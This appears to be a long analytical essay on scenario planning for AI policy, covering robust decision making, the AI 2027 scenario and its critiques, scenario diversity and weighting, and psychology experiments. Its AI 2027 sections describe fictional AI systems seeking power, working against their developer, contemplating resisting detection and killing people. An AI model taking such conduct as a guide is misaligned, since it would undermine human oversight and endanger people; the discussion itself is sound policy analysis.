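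Tools made for one scenario do not always work in another. Britain's preparations for severe influenza were of limited use against a virus that people without symptoms could spread. A measure designed for an extreme AI scenario may even do harm in a milder one. Strict controls on powerful models could prevent a catastrophe if AI were close to escaping human control, but otherwise they might mainly protect large companies from competitors.

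Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed rules can obstruct open-source development and the defensive use of current AI tools, and that nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. They also warn that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They therefore favour investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems.

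To find such investments, planners need to include some ordinary and good futures in the set. All the scenarios in the capability study are crises. The team found that every crisis could occur in at least two of the UK government's five scenarios for 2030, but few could occur in the scenario with the slowest progress. Defining failure by regret would help, because a plan that wasted money or prevented people from using a beneficial technology would also count as a failure. A health ministry could then test whether its approval rules would keep a reliable AI diagnostic tool out of hospitals for years, as well as whether they would let a dangerous one in.

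### Testing a policy inside one scenario

A single writer can look for weaknesses in a plan without a model or a panel. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges policy proponents to write a plausible scenario in which their policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer considers what would happen next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own best interests. If the policy works only because a rival government ignores an obvious opportunity to cheat, the writer has found a weak point.

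The group applies this test to laws that would make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In its scenario AI 2027, a fictional American company uses an AI system that it might not control to speed up its research 50-fold, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The company must either continue and risk losing control of the system or stop and give up its lead. The AI Futures Project argues that a liability law would do little to resolve this dilemma, although it might have prevented some risky public releases earlier in the scenario.

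The group also found a gap in its own proposals. While drafting a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that each country would need to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and also changed its current policy priorities.

Scenario scrutiny is good at finding missing steps like this one, which a simulation would overlook if its builders had assumed that countries could check on each other. But a single scenario cannot show how widespread a failure is. Liability might do little in a race between two companies and still prevent many cases of ordinary misuse. The AI Futures Project accepts that a policy can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem, and says that the ability to write a scenario in which the policy succeeds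 is a minimum requirement, not proof that the policy is good.

The result also depends on how the writer expects people to behave. One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim rather than in the national interest. The group replied that a scenario may include people who act against their own interests if the writer explains why they do. This makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to judge whether it is realistic.

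### No agreed model of AI's effects

Robust decision making usually needs a model, and nobody has a validated model of how AI capabilities change society. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes building a model that could generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy organisations. Its author had not seen anyone in the field use this kind of computational modelling.

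Supporters reply that the model only has to show what follows from different assumptions, not make accurate predictions, and that analysts can use several models when experts disagree about how the world works. For instance, they could test the inspection plan in one model where AI research speeds itself up and another where each advance is harder than the last. If the plan failed in both whenever the number of inspectors stayed flat, officials would have a good reason to hire more, whichever model they believed. Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, recommends using multiple models. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) also wants experts, decision-makers and the public to develop solutions together.

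Using several models does not help with something that all of them omit, such as the financial system. The LessWrong post adds that policy organisations that all adapted the same basic model could have the same blind spots, whereas organisations that plan separately are less likely to fail together. Human judgement is also an imperfect substitute for a model, because people find it hard to trace how a dozen uncertain factors interact.

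### Scenarios tied to a plan

Scenarios chosen in this way depend on which plans the analysts test. Scenarios that expose weaknesses in model inspections may be useless to a ministry planning to retrain workers. Whoever selects the plans therefore has considerable influence over the scenarios. An official could make a favoured policy look robust by comparing it only with weak alternatives or by testing it against an easy goal.

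Analysts can reduce this problem by including plans from people who disagree and by publishing their definition of failure. People who disagree may find it easier to agree on which conditions would make a plan fail than on how likely those conditions are. When a set of scenarios has to serve many users with different plans, its designers can choose scenarios that differ from each other as well as ones in which plans fail.

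The scenarios also need updating when plans or circumstances change. The American planning scenarios, written in the mid-2000s, continued to shape the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing scenarios at signposts agreed in advance. For anyone who assumes slow progress, Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signposts, which are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

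They advise against making the response automatic, because it is hard to define a threshold or know the right response in advance. A signpost may also come too late. The LessWrong post points out that governments and companies have reasons to keep important developments secret, so outsiders may learn of them only when they already have to act.

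## Working out one future in detail

A team with limited time can describe many futures briefly or one future thoroughly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, chose the second. Its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over AI research. China steals a copy of one system in early 2027, and by the end of that year AI is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, loses control of its AI, and almost everyone dies in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be aligned, though a small group may end up with enormous power.

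### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. Writing in this order meant that each period had to start where the previous one ended. CFG instead chose a combination of factors first and the order of events afterwards.

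The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and comments from more than 100 people. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing the companies and governments involved. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when OpenBrain has an AI system that outperforms its best programmers. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, this is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments would consider extreme moves after it. The choice between the two endings comes later in the story.

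The team wrote the racing ending first and then added the hopeful one, starting from roughly the same premises. In the podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team first tried to write a hopeful ending in which alignment needed more than a two- or three-month pause, but could not make the international politics believable. In the published version, OpenBrain solves alignment in a few months and is lucky that its solution works. A one-paragraph scenario called "international slowdown" would probably not have exposed the political difficulty.

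### Choosing what happens next

Always picking the most likely next event produces an unrealistic story. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who considers one month at a time will always leave it out, but over 30 months the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few such events, although each extra one would have been easy for critics to attack.

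For a similar reason, the scenario's date is earlier than the team expected. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI when they published. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and some of his co-authors' medians were later.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of happening. Each is unlikely enough to leave out of the scenario, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and any of them could delay AGI. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calls AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" and argues that surprises can slow AI development more than they can speed it up.

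### What the detail is for

Kokotajlo and colleagues find most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and want theirs to be concrete enough that people can later check who was right. For instance, they predict that only 4 per cent of respondents will name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the most important problem facing the US, where a vaguer forecast might say only that the public will be "fairly unconcerned".

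Critics of a detailed scenario also have to say which step they reject. One reader, Wei Dai, questioned the moment when OpenBrain catches its AI system Agent-4 working against it, asking why such a capable system would not see this coming and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered several answers, including that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at company politics, or that the committee in charge might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that the objection could be a reason to doubt the hopeful ending.

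Some specific objections can be answered with a calculation. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that US tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent. The AI Futures Project replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows by 17 per cent in about six weeks, so the tariffs alone would probably not delay AGI by more than a few months.

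The drawback of a single detailed scenario is that readers cannot easily tell which details the writers are confident about, or which ones the conclusion depends on. The AI Futures Project concedes this, and says perhaps the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one scenario. In AI 2027, the team had to give its AI systems particular goals. It chose ones such as gaining power and resources, which are useful for almost any other purpose, but Lifland recalls giving that version a probability of only 10 or 20 per cent.

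### The arithmetic of joined steps

A long scenario can be improbable even when every step is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, that falls to about 11 per cent.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, uses far lower probabilities. He supposes that the darker ending requires eight things to happen, each with a 5 per cent chance, and multiplies those chances to get about 4 in 100 billion. He also complains that the team gives no probabilities for other scenarios and never explains how developers would build each new AI system.

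For simplicity, Marcus treats the eight steps as independent when he multiplies their probabilities. But some steps in AI 2027 make later ones much more likely. For instance, an AI system that can do all of a company's programming brings fully automated research closer. If the first step had a 5 per cent chance and each of the other seven had a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight happening would be about 0.14 per cent, which is still small but 36 million times Marcus's figure.

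The combined probability also depends on whether the claim includes the dates. Marcus notes that a delay in one step pushes back the rest of the timeline. All eight steps are therefore less likely to happen on schedule than to happen eventually, and a government deciding whether to prepare needs to know both probabilities.

### When one scenario can stand for many

The usual reply is that any specific future is improbable, including the one that will happen. Daniel Filan suggests in his AXRP interview with Lifland that the world will contain many unlikely details however it turns out. Lifland largely agrees, and says the team tried to get the most important points right and then had to fill in the rest. On this view, AI 2027 represents a family of similar futures.

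A family of similar scenarios can be much more probable than any one of them. Suppose a story has ten independent details, each with five equally likely versions. The exact story has a chance of about one in 10 million. But if a lesson depends on only two of those details, and holds for three of the five versions of each, the probability that it applies is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. A lesson that depends on every step, however, is no more probable than the story itself. With ten steps at 90 per cent each, that probability is about 35 per cent.

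Readers therefore have to check, one lesson at a time, whether AI 2027 can represent a family of scenarios. One lesson is that people could lose control of AI long before they see any harm. In the racing ending, AI kills people with a biological weapon in 2030, but Lifland places the point of no return at the end of 2027. Lifland also thinks an AI with the wrong goals is less likely than not to kill everyone. Even if it kept people alive but powerless, developers would still have needed to detect the problem by 2027.

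Another lesson is that a great deal depends on whether one leading company slows down. This lesson is more fragile because it assumes that a single company would be clearly ahead, which Harms doubts. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an alternative scenario on the group's blog, three dominant American companies are competing in early 2027. If OpenBrain paused, the other two could carry on, so a plan that relied on persuading OpenBrain would achieve much less.

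The lessons of a scenario also depend on how fast it unfolds. AI 2027 allows about a year between automated coding and superintelligence. Lifland later gave a median of two years for that interval and roughly a one in five chance that it would exceed ten. Over ten years, governments could pass laws, see how they worked and amend them, so a lesson about emergency powers drawn from the faster scenario might not apply.

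The tabletop exercises are a partial test, because players make different choices in each game. Most games end with superintelligence and all include cyberattacks, but the AI follows human intentions in only some, and a few escalate to world war. A planner can therefore rely more on the lesson about cyberattacks than on either ending. But every game starts from the same situation in April 2027, so the exercises cannot show what would happen if the world reached that stage differently, or not at all.

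The family argument is also easy to abuse, because writers can always say that a failed prediction was only a detail. They could prevent this by publishing a list of the scenario's main lessons and the assumptions each one needs.

### Paying other people for breadth

The team tried to get a wider range of futures from its readers. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast. In one early response, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the rapid phase of AI progress into the 2030s. If each shock had the 30 per cent chance used in the team's own illustration, all three would occur together only about 3 per cent of the time.

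Lifland was disappointed by how little high-quality work followed AI 2027, given how much attention it received. The $2,500 prize may be part of the reason, since it would pay for only a small fraction of a comparable effort. Lifland started the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, and three people then worked on it full time for the last nine months. People who start from AI 2027 are also likely to change its events but keep its underlying theory.

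### Open criticism instead of journal review

AI 2027 appeared on its own website, along with the forecasts and computer code behind it. In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal published a long attack on the model of when AI would outperform the best programmers. The model extended METR's trend in the length of task that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of task length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months and so on, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

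4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, however short it starts. Another critic, Peter Johnson, objected that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said that the reasons for expecting accelerating growth would not apply to a sloth.

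In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group admitted several errors and said it had paid each critic $500. Under Lifland's assumptions, the corrections moved the model's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. They cut the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to 30 per cent.

The group still treats accelerating growth as a possibility, and now thinks it should have given it more than the original 45 per cent weight. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on the length of task it could do, and that a steady exponential trend can never reach that point. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it does not establish when it would start or how strong it would be.

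The writer Steve Newman challenged the theory behind the next stage, from automated research to superintelligence. Newman reads the team's forecast as requiring AI to speed up research about 250-fold, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that implies the slowest part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If 1 per cent of the work stays at human speed, the total speed-up cannot exceed 100-fold. For a 250-fold speed-up, that share must be 0.4 per cent or less.

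The team endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI systems would by then be better than the best researchers at every task, so no task would still be done at human speed. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck. The disagreement was then about how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same computers, which nobody could settle by correcting the code.

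AI 2027 faced a harder test than most journal articles do, and faced it quickly, as titotal's critique came out about two months after the scenario. The response to the critique mentions a similar case, in which correcting key figures in Davidson's model of AI progress would move its median from around 2040 to around 2030. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi argues that publishing a detailed wrong answer is how a writer gets thoughtful criticism. AI 2027's fame also helped it attract criticism, as its website had almost a million visitors within a few weeks.

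The corrections also came after publication and did not change the story. Lifland says the team built the timeline model late and used it mainly to explain its reasoning, because moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Readers of the story, who included US Vice President JD Vance, could easily miss the later dates. A journal could have insisted on corrections before publication.

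### A scenario that recommends a course

The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), sets out "Plan A", which is what the group thinks should happen rather than what it expects. In 2029, the US and China agree to stop racing. AI companies publish their research, inspectors check the data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. *AI 2040* recommends adopting the plan, but presents the effects that follow as predictions.

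This changes the rule for choosing events. In AI 2027, the team looked for events that were likely, or at least plausible, at every step. Plan A requires American decisions to be good and everything else to be believable. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes the US acts wisely, while other countries still try to cheat when they have a reason to.

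A low probability of adoption is therefore a weaker objection to Plan A than it would be to a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of being adopted. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt it. These figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe.

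A government considering the plan would find it more useful to compare the 15 per cent risk under the plan with the risk without it. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, because decision-makers can't tell from an event's probability alone whether a particular action would change it.

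The detail again gives critics something specific to dispute. The team estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is one reason the plan does not delay superintelligence for much longer. If inspectors missed 5 per cent of the chips, the safe delay would probably be shorter.

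But writers who are free to assume good decisions can also assume away the hardest part of a plan. One reader, Tóth Csaba, objected that by 2028 American politicians would have to accept the AI safety community's view of a race with China. Tóth also asked why a government that was so worried would leave AI companies in private hands. Calling the plan a recommendation does not answer this, because a single government's decisions still need to be consistent with one another.

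## How many scenarios to keep and whether to weight them

One detailed scenario can represent a family of similar futures, but most planners need to cover more than one family. They have to decide how many scenarios to keep and whether to tell readers how likely each one is. These decisions are linked because averaging results over an unweighted set treats the scenarios as equally likely, so adding one reduces the influence of all the others.

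### Measuring diversity

If planners describe each scenario by the states of its factors, they can measure the distance between two scenarios by counting the factors on which they differ. A diverse set is one whose members are far apart. Suppose a team has four two-state factors, which give 16 combinations, and room for three scenarios. It could choose either of these sets:

| Scenario | AI progress | US–China rivalry | Safety agreement | Powerful open-weight models |
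|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered 1 | Slow | Low | No | No |
| Clustered 2 | Slow | Low | No | Yes |
| Clustered 3 | Slow | Low | Yes | No |
| Spread 1 | Slow | Low | No | No |
| Spread 2 | Fast | High | Yes | No |
| Spread 3 | Slow | High | Yes | Yes |

In the clustered set, the three distances are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. In the spread set, they are 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 8. That is the highest total possible for three scenarios, because each factor adds at most 2, which happens when two scenarios share one value and the third has the other.

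The total distance can be high even when two scenarios are almost the same. If the team kept Clustered 1 and 2 and added the exact opposite of Clustered 1, the distances would be 1, 4 and 3, which also add up to 8. The distance between the closest pair is therefore worth checking as well as the total.

The same approach works for factors with more than two states. The UK government's first AI scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on five factors, so the differences between two scenarios can add up to at most 20. The most distant pair, "AI Disappoints" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI", are 13 apart. "AI 'Wild West'" and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" are only 5 apart, as are "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". The differences across all ten pairs add up to 88. Access to AI contributes 24 of this and global cooperation only 10. This check would have shown the team how little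 its scenarios varied on cooperation.

In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (2016), Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues developed Scenario Diversity Analysis to correct two common faults in sets of scenarios. Some sets are conservative, with every scenario close to business as usual, and others are unbalanced, with an arbitrary mix of conservative and extreme scenarios. The method takes a list of factors and their possible states and finds sets of scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible. A computer can do this even when there are far too many sets to compare by hand. For example, the 210 combinations left by CFG's rules allow about 3.2 billion different sets of five.

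Carlsen and colleagues applied the method to the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios and found that the set was not maximally diverse. The IPCC may have had good reasons for avoiding some of the most distant combinations, so this finding alone doesn't make the set a bad one.

### How much a small set can cover

To check how well a set represents the futures it leaves out, planners can measure how far each excluded combination is from the nearest scenario in the set. Distances between the chosen scenarios do not show this. In the example, 13 of the 16 combinations are either in the spread set or differ from one of its scenarios on a single factor, compared with 10 for the clustered set.

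Adding a fourth scenario to the spread set, with fast progress, low rivalry, no agreement and open-weight models, would mean that any of the 16 combinations not in the set differed from one of its scenarios on only one factor. The same would therefore be true of any fifth scenario. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) describe this trade-off between covering more possibilities and adding redundant scenarios in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*. They measured the diversity of six major global sets and found that these did relatively well, but questioned how many scenarios such sets should contain and whether the classic ways of constructing them are adequate.

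The number of scenarios needed grows quickly with the number of factors. Nine factors with two states each give 512 combinations. If each scenario covers itself and the nine combinations that differ from it in one factor, covering all 512 would take at least 52 scenarios. Covering only the 210 combinations that CFG's rules left would take at least 21, more than twice CFG's limit of ten.

But a planner may not need to represent every factor equally well. If only three of the nine affect a particular decision, they form eight combinations. Two scenarios with opposite states on all three factors are close to all eight, since each combination differs from one of the two scenarios in at most one factor. A ministry with one decision to make can therefore manage with fewer scenarios than a think tank writing for many users.

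The IPCC dealt with this by publishing scenarios at several levels of detail. Its 2000 report on emissions had 40 scenarios from six modelling teams, based on four storylines. For users who could not run all 40, the IPCC identified six groups of scenarios as among the "smallest subsets" that captured the range of uncertainty. It recommended using more than one storyline in most analyses, and warned that the important uncertainties could differ from one use to another.

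### Distant scenarios can be implausible

Distance says nothing about whether a scenario could happen. Two of the three scenarios in the spread set combine high rivalry with a binding safety agreement, which many planners would rule out as contradictory. Once they have removed such combinations, they can still find a set with a total distance of 8. One example has these members:

- slow progress, high rivalry, no agreement and no open-weight models
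- fast progress, low rivalry, an agreement and open-weight models
- slow progress, low rivalry, no agreement and open-weight models

In this case, testing for contradictions first does not make the set less diverse. It would if the planners had banned many pairs, and the set would then depend largely on their judgement about those pairs.

The measure also weights every factor equally by default. If a team lists chip supply and computing power as separate factors, two scenarios that differ on one will usually differ on the other, so the measure counts a single difference twice. Two scenarios can also be far apart on the measure but lead to the same decisions.

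In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016), Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues addressed that last problem by looking for scenarios that both expose weaknesses in a policy and differ from each other. They applied the method to infrastructure in three African river basins, the Volta, the Orange and the Zambezi, and added the selection criteria one at a time to see how each affected the choice.

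The two criteria work better together. Suppose a planned dam would fail in a long drought or if farmers upstream took much more water. The worst runs of the model may all be droughts, so an analyst who looks only for failures could end up with three versions of the same drought. One who looks only for diversity could choose three very different futures in which the dam works. An analyst who uses both criteria would probably include one drought and one future with heavy water use upstream.

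### Searching for different outcomes

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) treats scenario planning as a search for diverse plans, a problem that computer scientists already have tools to solve. An analyst lists the actors, their aims, the actions open to them and the conditions each action requires. A program then searches for sequences of events that start from the present and stay within a set number of steps. Each actor's moves must serve its aims, respond to another actor or prepare for a later move that does one of these. The program returns one sequence for each distinct outcome it can reach and does not rank them by likelihood.

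In one test, Abdelwahed and colleagues started from relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the US on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 outcomes. The program could reach eight of these outcomes within five events. Five pairs went to war in at least one scenario, including all three pairs that fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the US. Five pairs picked at random would have had a 2 per cent chance of including all three.

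However, the researchers built the test after the wars had happened, and five of the six countries they chose had fought in them. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. The scenarios' stories of how the wars start are also less accurate than their outcomes. In the scenario for Russia's invasion, Ukraine asks Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In the simplest scenario for a war between Iran and the US, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the US did. A planner could have used the set to anticipate which wars to prepare for, but not how they would start.

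The limit of five events also excluded some outcomes. No scenario has more than two wars, although all three real wars were under way at once for a few days in June 2025. Raising the limit to seven would have increased the number of outcomes from eight to 11. Another rule requires every scenario to differ from what the organisation expects. The organisation expected none of the pairs to be at war, so the set has no peaceful future.

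*Polyscene* also uses a weaker standard of diversity than Carlsen's method. Two outcomes count as different if they differ on a single pair of countries, so a war between Iran and Israel is one scenario, and the same war plus a war between Iran and the US is another. This makes the set more complete within its limits, but several of the scenarios are similar.

### Whether to assign probabilities

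The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods for its AI scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than about which was most probable. A low probability might also give busy officials an excuse to skip a scenario.

The main objection to leaving scenarios unweighted is that readers will estimate the probabilities anyway, and probably less carefully than the experts would have. Climate researchers had this argument after the IPCC published its 40 emissions scenarios, which it called "equally valid" and gave no probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios,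 replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as scientific evidence. The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, from its 2001 assessment, notes that some analysts wanted to avoid numerical estimates until empirical information was available, because they saw science as resting on testing, not subjective judgement. But a government that has to act before then will still rely on someone's judgement.

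Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, argue that decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities fit their own values and priorities. They are replying to the argument that without experts' estimates, decision-makers will make politically motivated ones. Publishing expert estimates would therefore not necessarily keep politics out, and it could lead governments to concentrate resources too narrowly on the futures that experts considered likely.

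Lempert and colleagues still accept probabilities for some uncertainties. Researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing models with temperature records going back to 1856. They can't estimate how economies and technologies will develop over a century in the same way, because those may change in ways that past data do not show. A similar division would make sense for AI. A planner could assign rough probabilities to how long a task AI systems will be able to complete next year, because METR has measured the trend, but has no such record for binding agreements between the US and China on advanced AI.

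Researchers still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) argues that the lack of probabilities strongly limits the use of climate scenarios. Policymakers need to know which dangers are pressing and which are remote, and investors cannot price an asset without some expectation of its future earnings. But the need for probabilities does not make the available estimates reliable. Other researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* (2021) acknowledges that there is still no consensus on the right distribution.

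### How duplicates can change a decision

Leaving out probabilities does not keep weights out of a decision. Suppose a government compares two plans in three futures and scores the results out of 10:

| Plan | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | Average of the three | Average with two more take-off variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

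With equal weights, plan A wins by 6.0 to 5.7. If someone adds two more versions of the take-off future, perhaps with different companies in the lead, and the plans score the same in them as in the original, plan B wins by 6.2 to 4.4. The result changes because the take-off future's share of the average has risen from a third to three fifths, although nobody has learned anything about how likely a take-off is. One extra version would have been enough to reverse the result.

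Selection rules therefore affect decisions even when every scenario they admit is sound. A permissive rule lets a group that is worried about take-off, or one that dismisses it, give its view more weight by submitting more variants. A strict rule has a similar effect if researchers have published many papers about one kind of future and few about another.

People have sometimes mistaken the share of published scenarios for a probability. Climate researchers developed RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, to represent the top 10 per cent of scenarios available in 2007, ranked by warming effect. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this does not imply a 10 per cent chance of exceeding RCP8.5, because nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely.

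Merging the duplicates restores plan A's lead in the example, but equal weights are still arbitrary. An analyst who saw slow progress and steady progress as two versions of a future without a take-off could give that future half the weight and take-off the other half. Plan B would then lead by 6.0 to 5.0.

It is more informative to report the probability at which the two plans are equally good. If the chance of a take-off is p, plan A's expected score is 8 − 6p and plan B's is 5 + 2p. These are equal when p is 37.5 per cent, so officials should prefer plan B only if they think a take-off is likelier than that. As with the extra inspectors, they can disagree about the exact figure and still choose the same plan. Lempert and colleagues recommend presenting probabilities this way, as a summary of what a decision depends on, partly because people tend to mistake a published distribution for the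 true likelihood of events.

### Correcting for duplicates in large sets

Duplicates are a bigger problem in the IPCC's database, where many scenarios come from the same models and projects. The panel has sometimes removed them by hand. For a 2018 special report, it left 13 scenarios from one modelling group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions hardly varied, but kept them for other parts of the report.

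Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, propose a general method. They point out that including or excluding a scenario amounts to giving it a weight of 1 or 0, and they allow values in between:

weight = relevance × quality ÷ D

Relevance and quality each range from 0 to 1. D measures how much a scenario duplicates others in the set. For a single variable, such as carbon dioxide emissions, the formula is

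D = 1 + Σ exp(−S² ÷ σ²), summed over all the other scenarios,

where S is the distance between the two scenarios' values over time, and σ sets how close they must be to count as similar. If two scenarios are identical and unlike any others, S is 0 and D is 2, so each counts half. If they are a distance σ apart, each has a weight of about 0.73, and at twice that distance the reduction almost disappears.

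The choice of σ can decide the result. If the three take-off variants are identical, each gets a weight of one third and plan A wins again. If they are all a distance σ from each other, and the other two futures are far from every other scenario, the take-off variants together get about 46 per cent of the total weight and plan B wins. Beath and colleagues based σ on how much different models disagree when they run the same scenario, a choice they call informed but illustrative.

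They tested the method on the IPCC's latest database, using eight variables that included emissions, economic output and carbon prices. They started with 15 variables but reduced the number because many were correlated. Among 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, correcting for duplicates moved the median year for reaching global net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088.

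The difference would be large for a government that used the median as a target, but most results changed much less. The median date for net-zero carbon dioxide moved by less than a year. Only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero for all greenhouse gases this century, so the median across all 97 is probably among the latest of those 50 dates, where a small change in weights can move it by many years. Among the 50 alone, the median moved by only three years, from 2071 to 2068.

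The method also lets planners compromise between strict and permissive inclusion. They can keep a scenario with thin evidence but give it a low quality weight, so that it remains visible with little effect on the averages. But Beath and colleagues warn that people could choose weights to support a conclusion they already favour, and ask researchers to report and justify their weights. Rewarding diversity alone may also give too much influence to scenarios that rely on barely realistic technology, and encourage people to write more of them. Similar results from different models may be independent support for a conclusion rather than duplication.

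AI scenario sets are small enough for a planner to find most duplicates by reading them. Problems are more likely when someone combines sets from several organisations and treats their agreement as independent evidence. The Centre for Future Generations used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper benchmark, and its expert reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later wrote the OECD's scenarios, also contributed to the Centre's. If all three sets agreed on some point, a planner would need to check whether the teams had reached it separately before tripling its weight. Weighting also couldn't make up for a future that all three had left out.

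## Experiments on how scenarios affect judgement

Readers of an unweighted scenario set still form some idea of how likely each scenario is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how such estimates change when people see a longer list of possibilities or a more detailed story. Their experiments used broken-down cars, hospital patients and Cold War crises rather than AI, but the participants, much like those readers, had to judge the likelihood of possibilities that someone else had chosen to describe.

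### Leaving causes off a list

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 students saw six main causes and a seventh category called "all other problems". Another 29 saw a tree without three of the causes. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category. The instructions said the estimates should sum to 100 and the main categories probably didn't cover everything.

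The next table compares the average answers, in per cent, with what the second group would have answered if it had moved the missing causes into "all other problems" and what it would have answered if it had forgotten them. Both hypothetical results are calculated from the full-list figures.

| Cause | Full list, actual | Short list, if students allowed for missing causes | Short list, if students forgot them | Short list, actual |
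|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | – | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | – | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |

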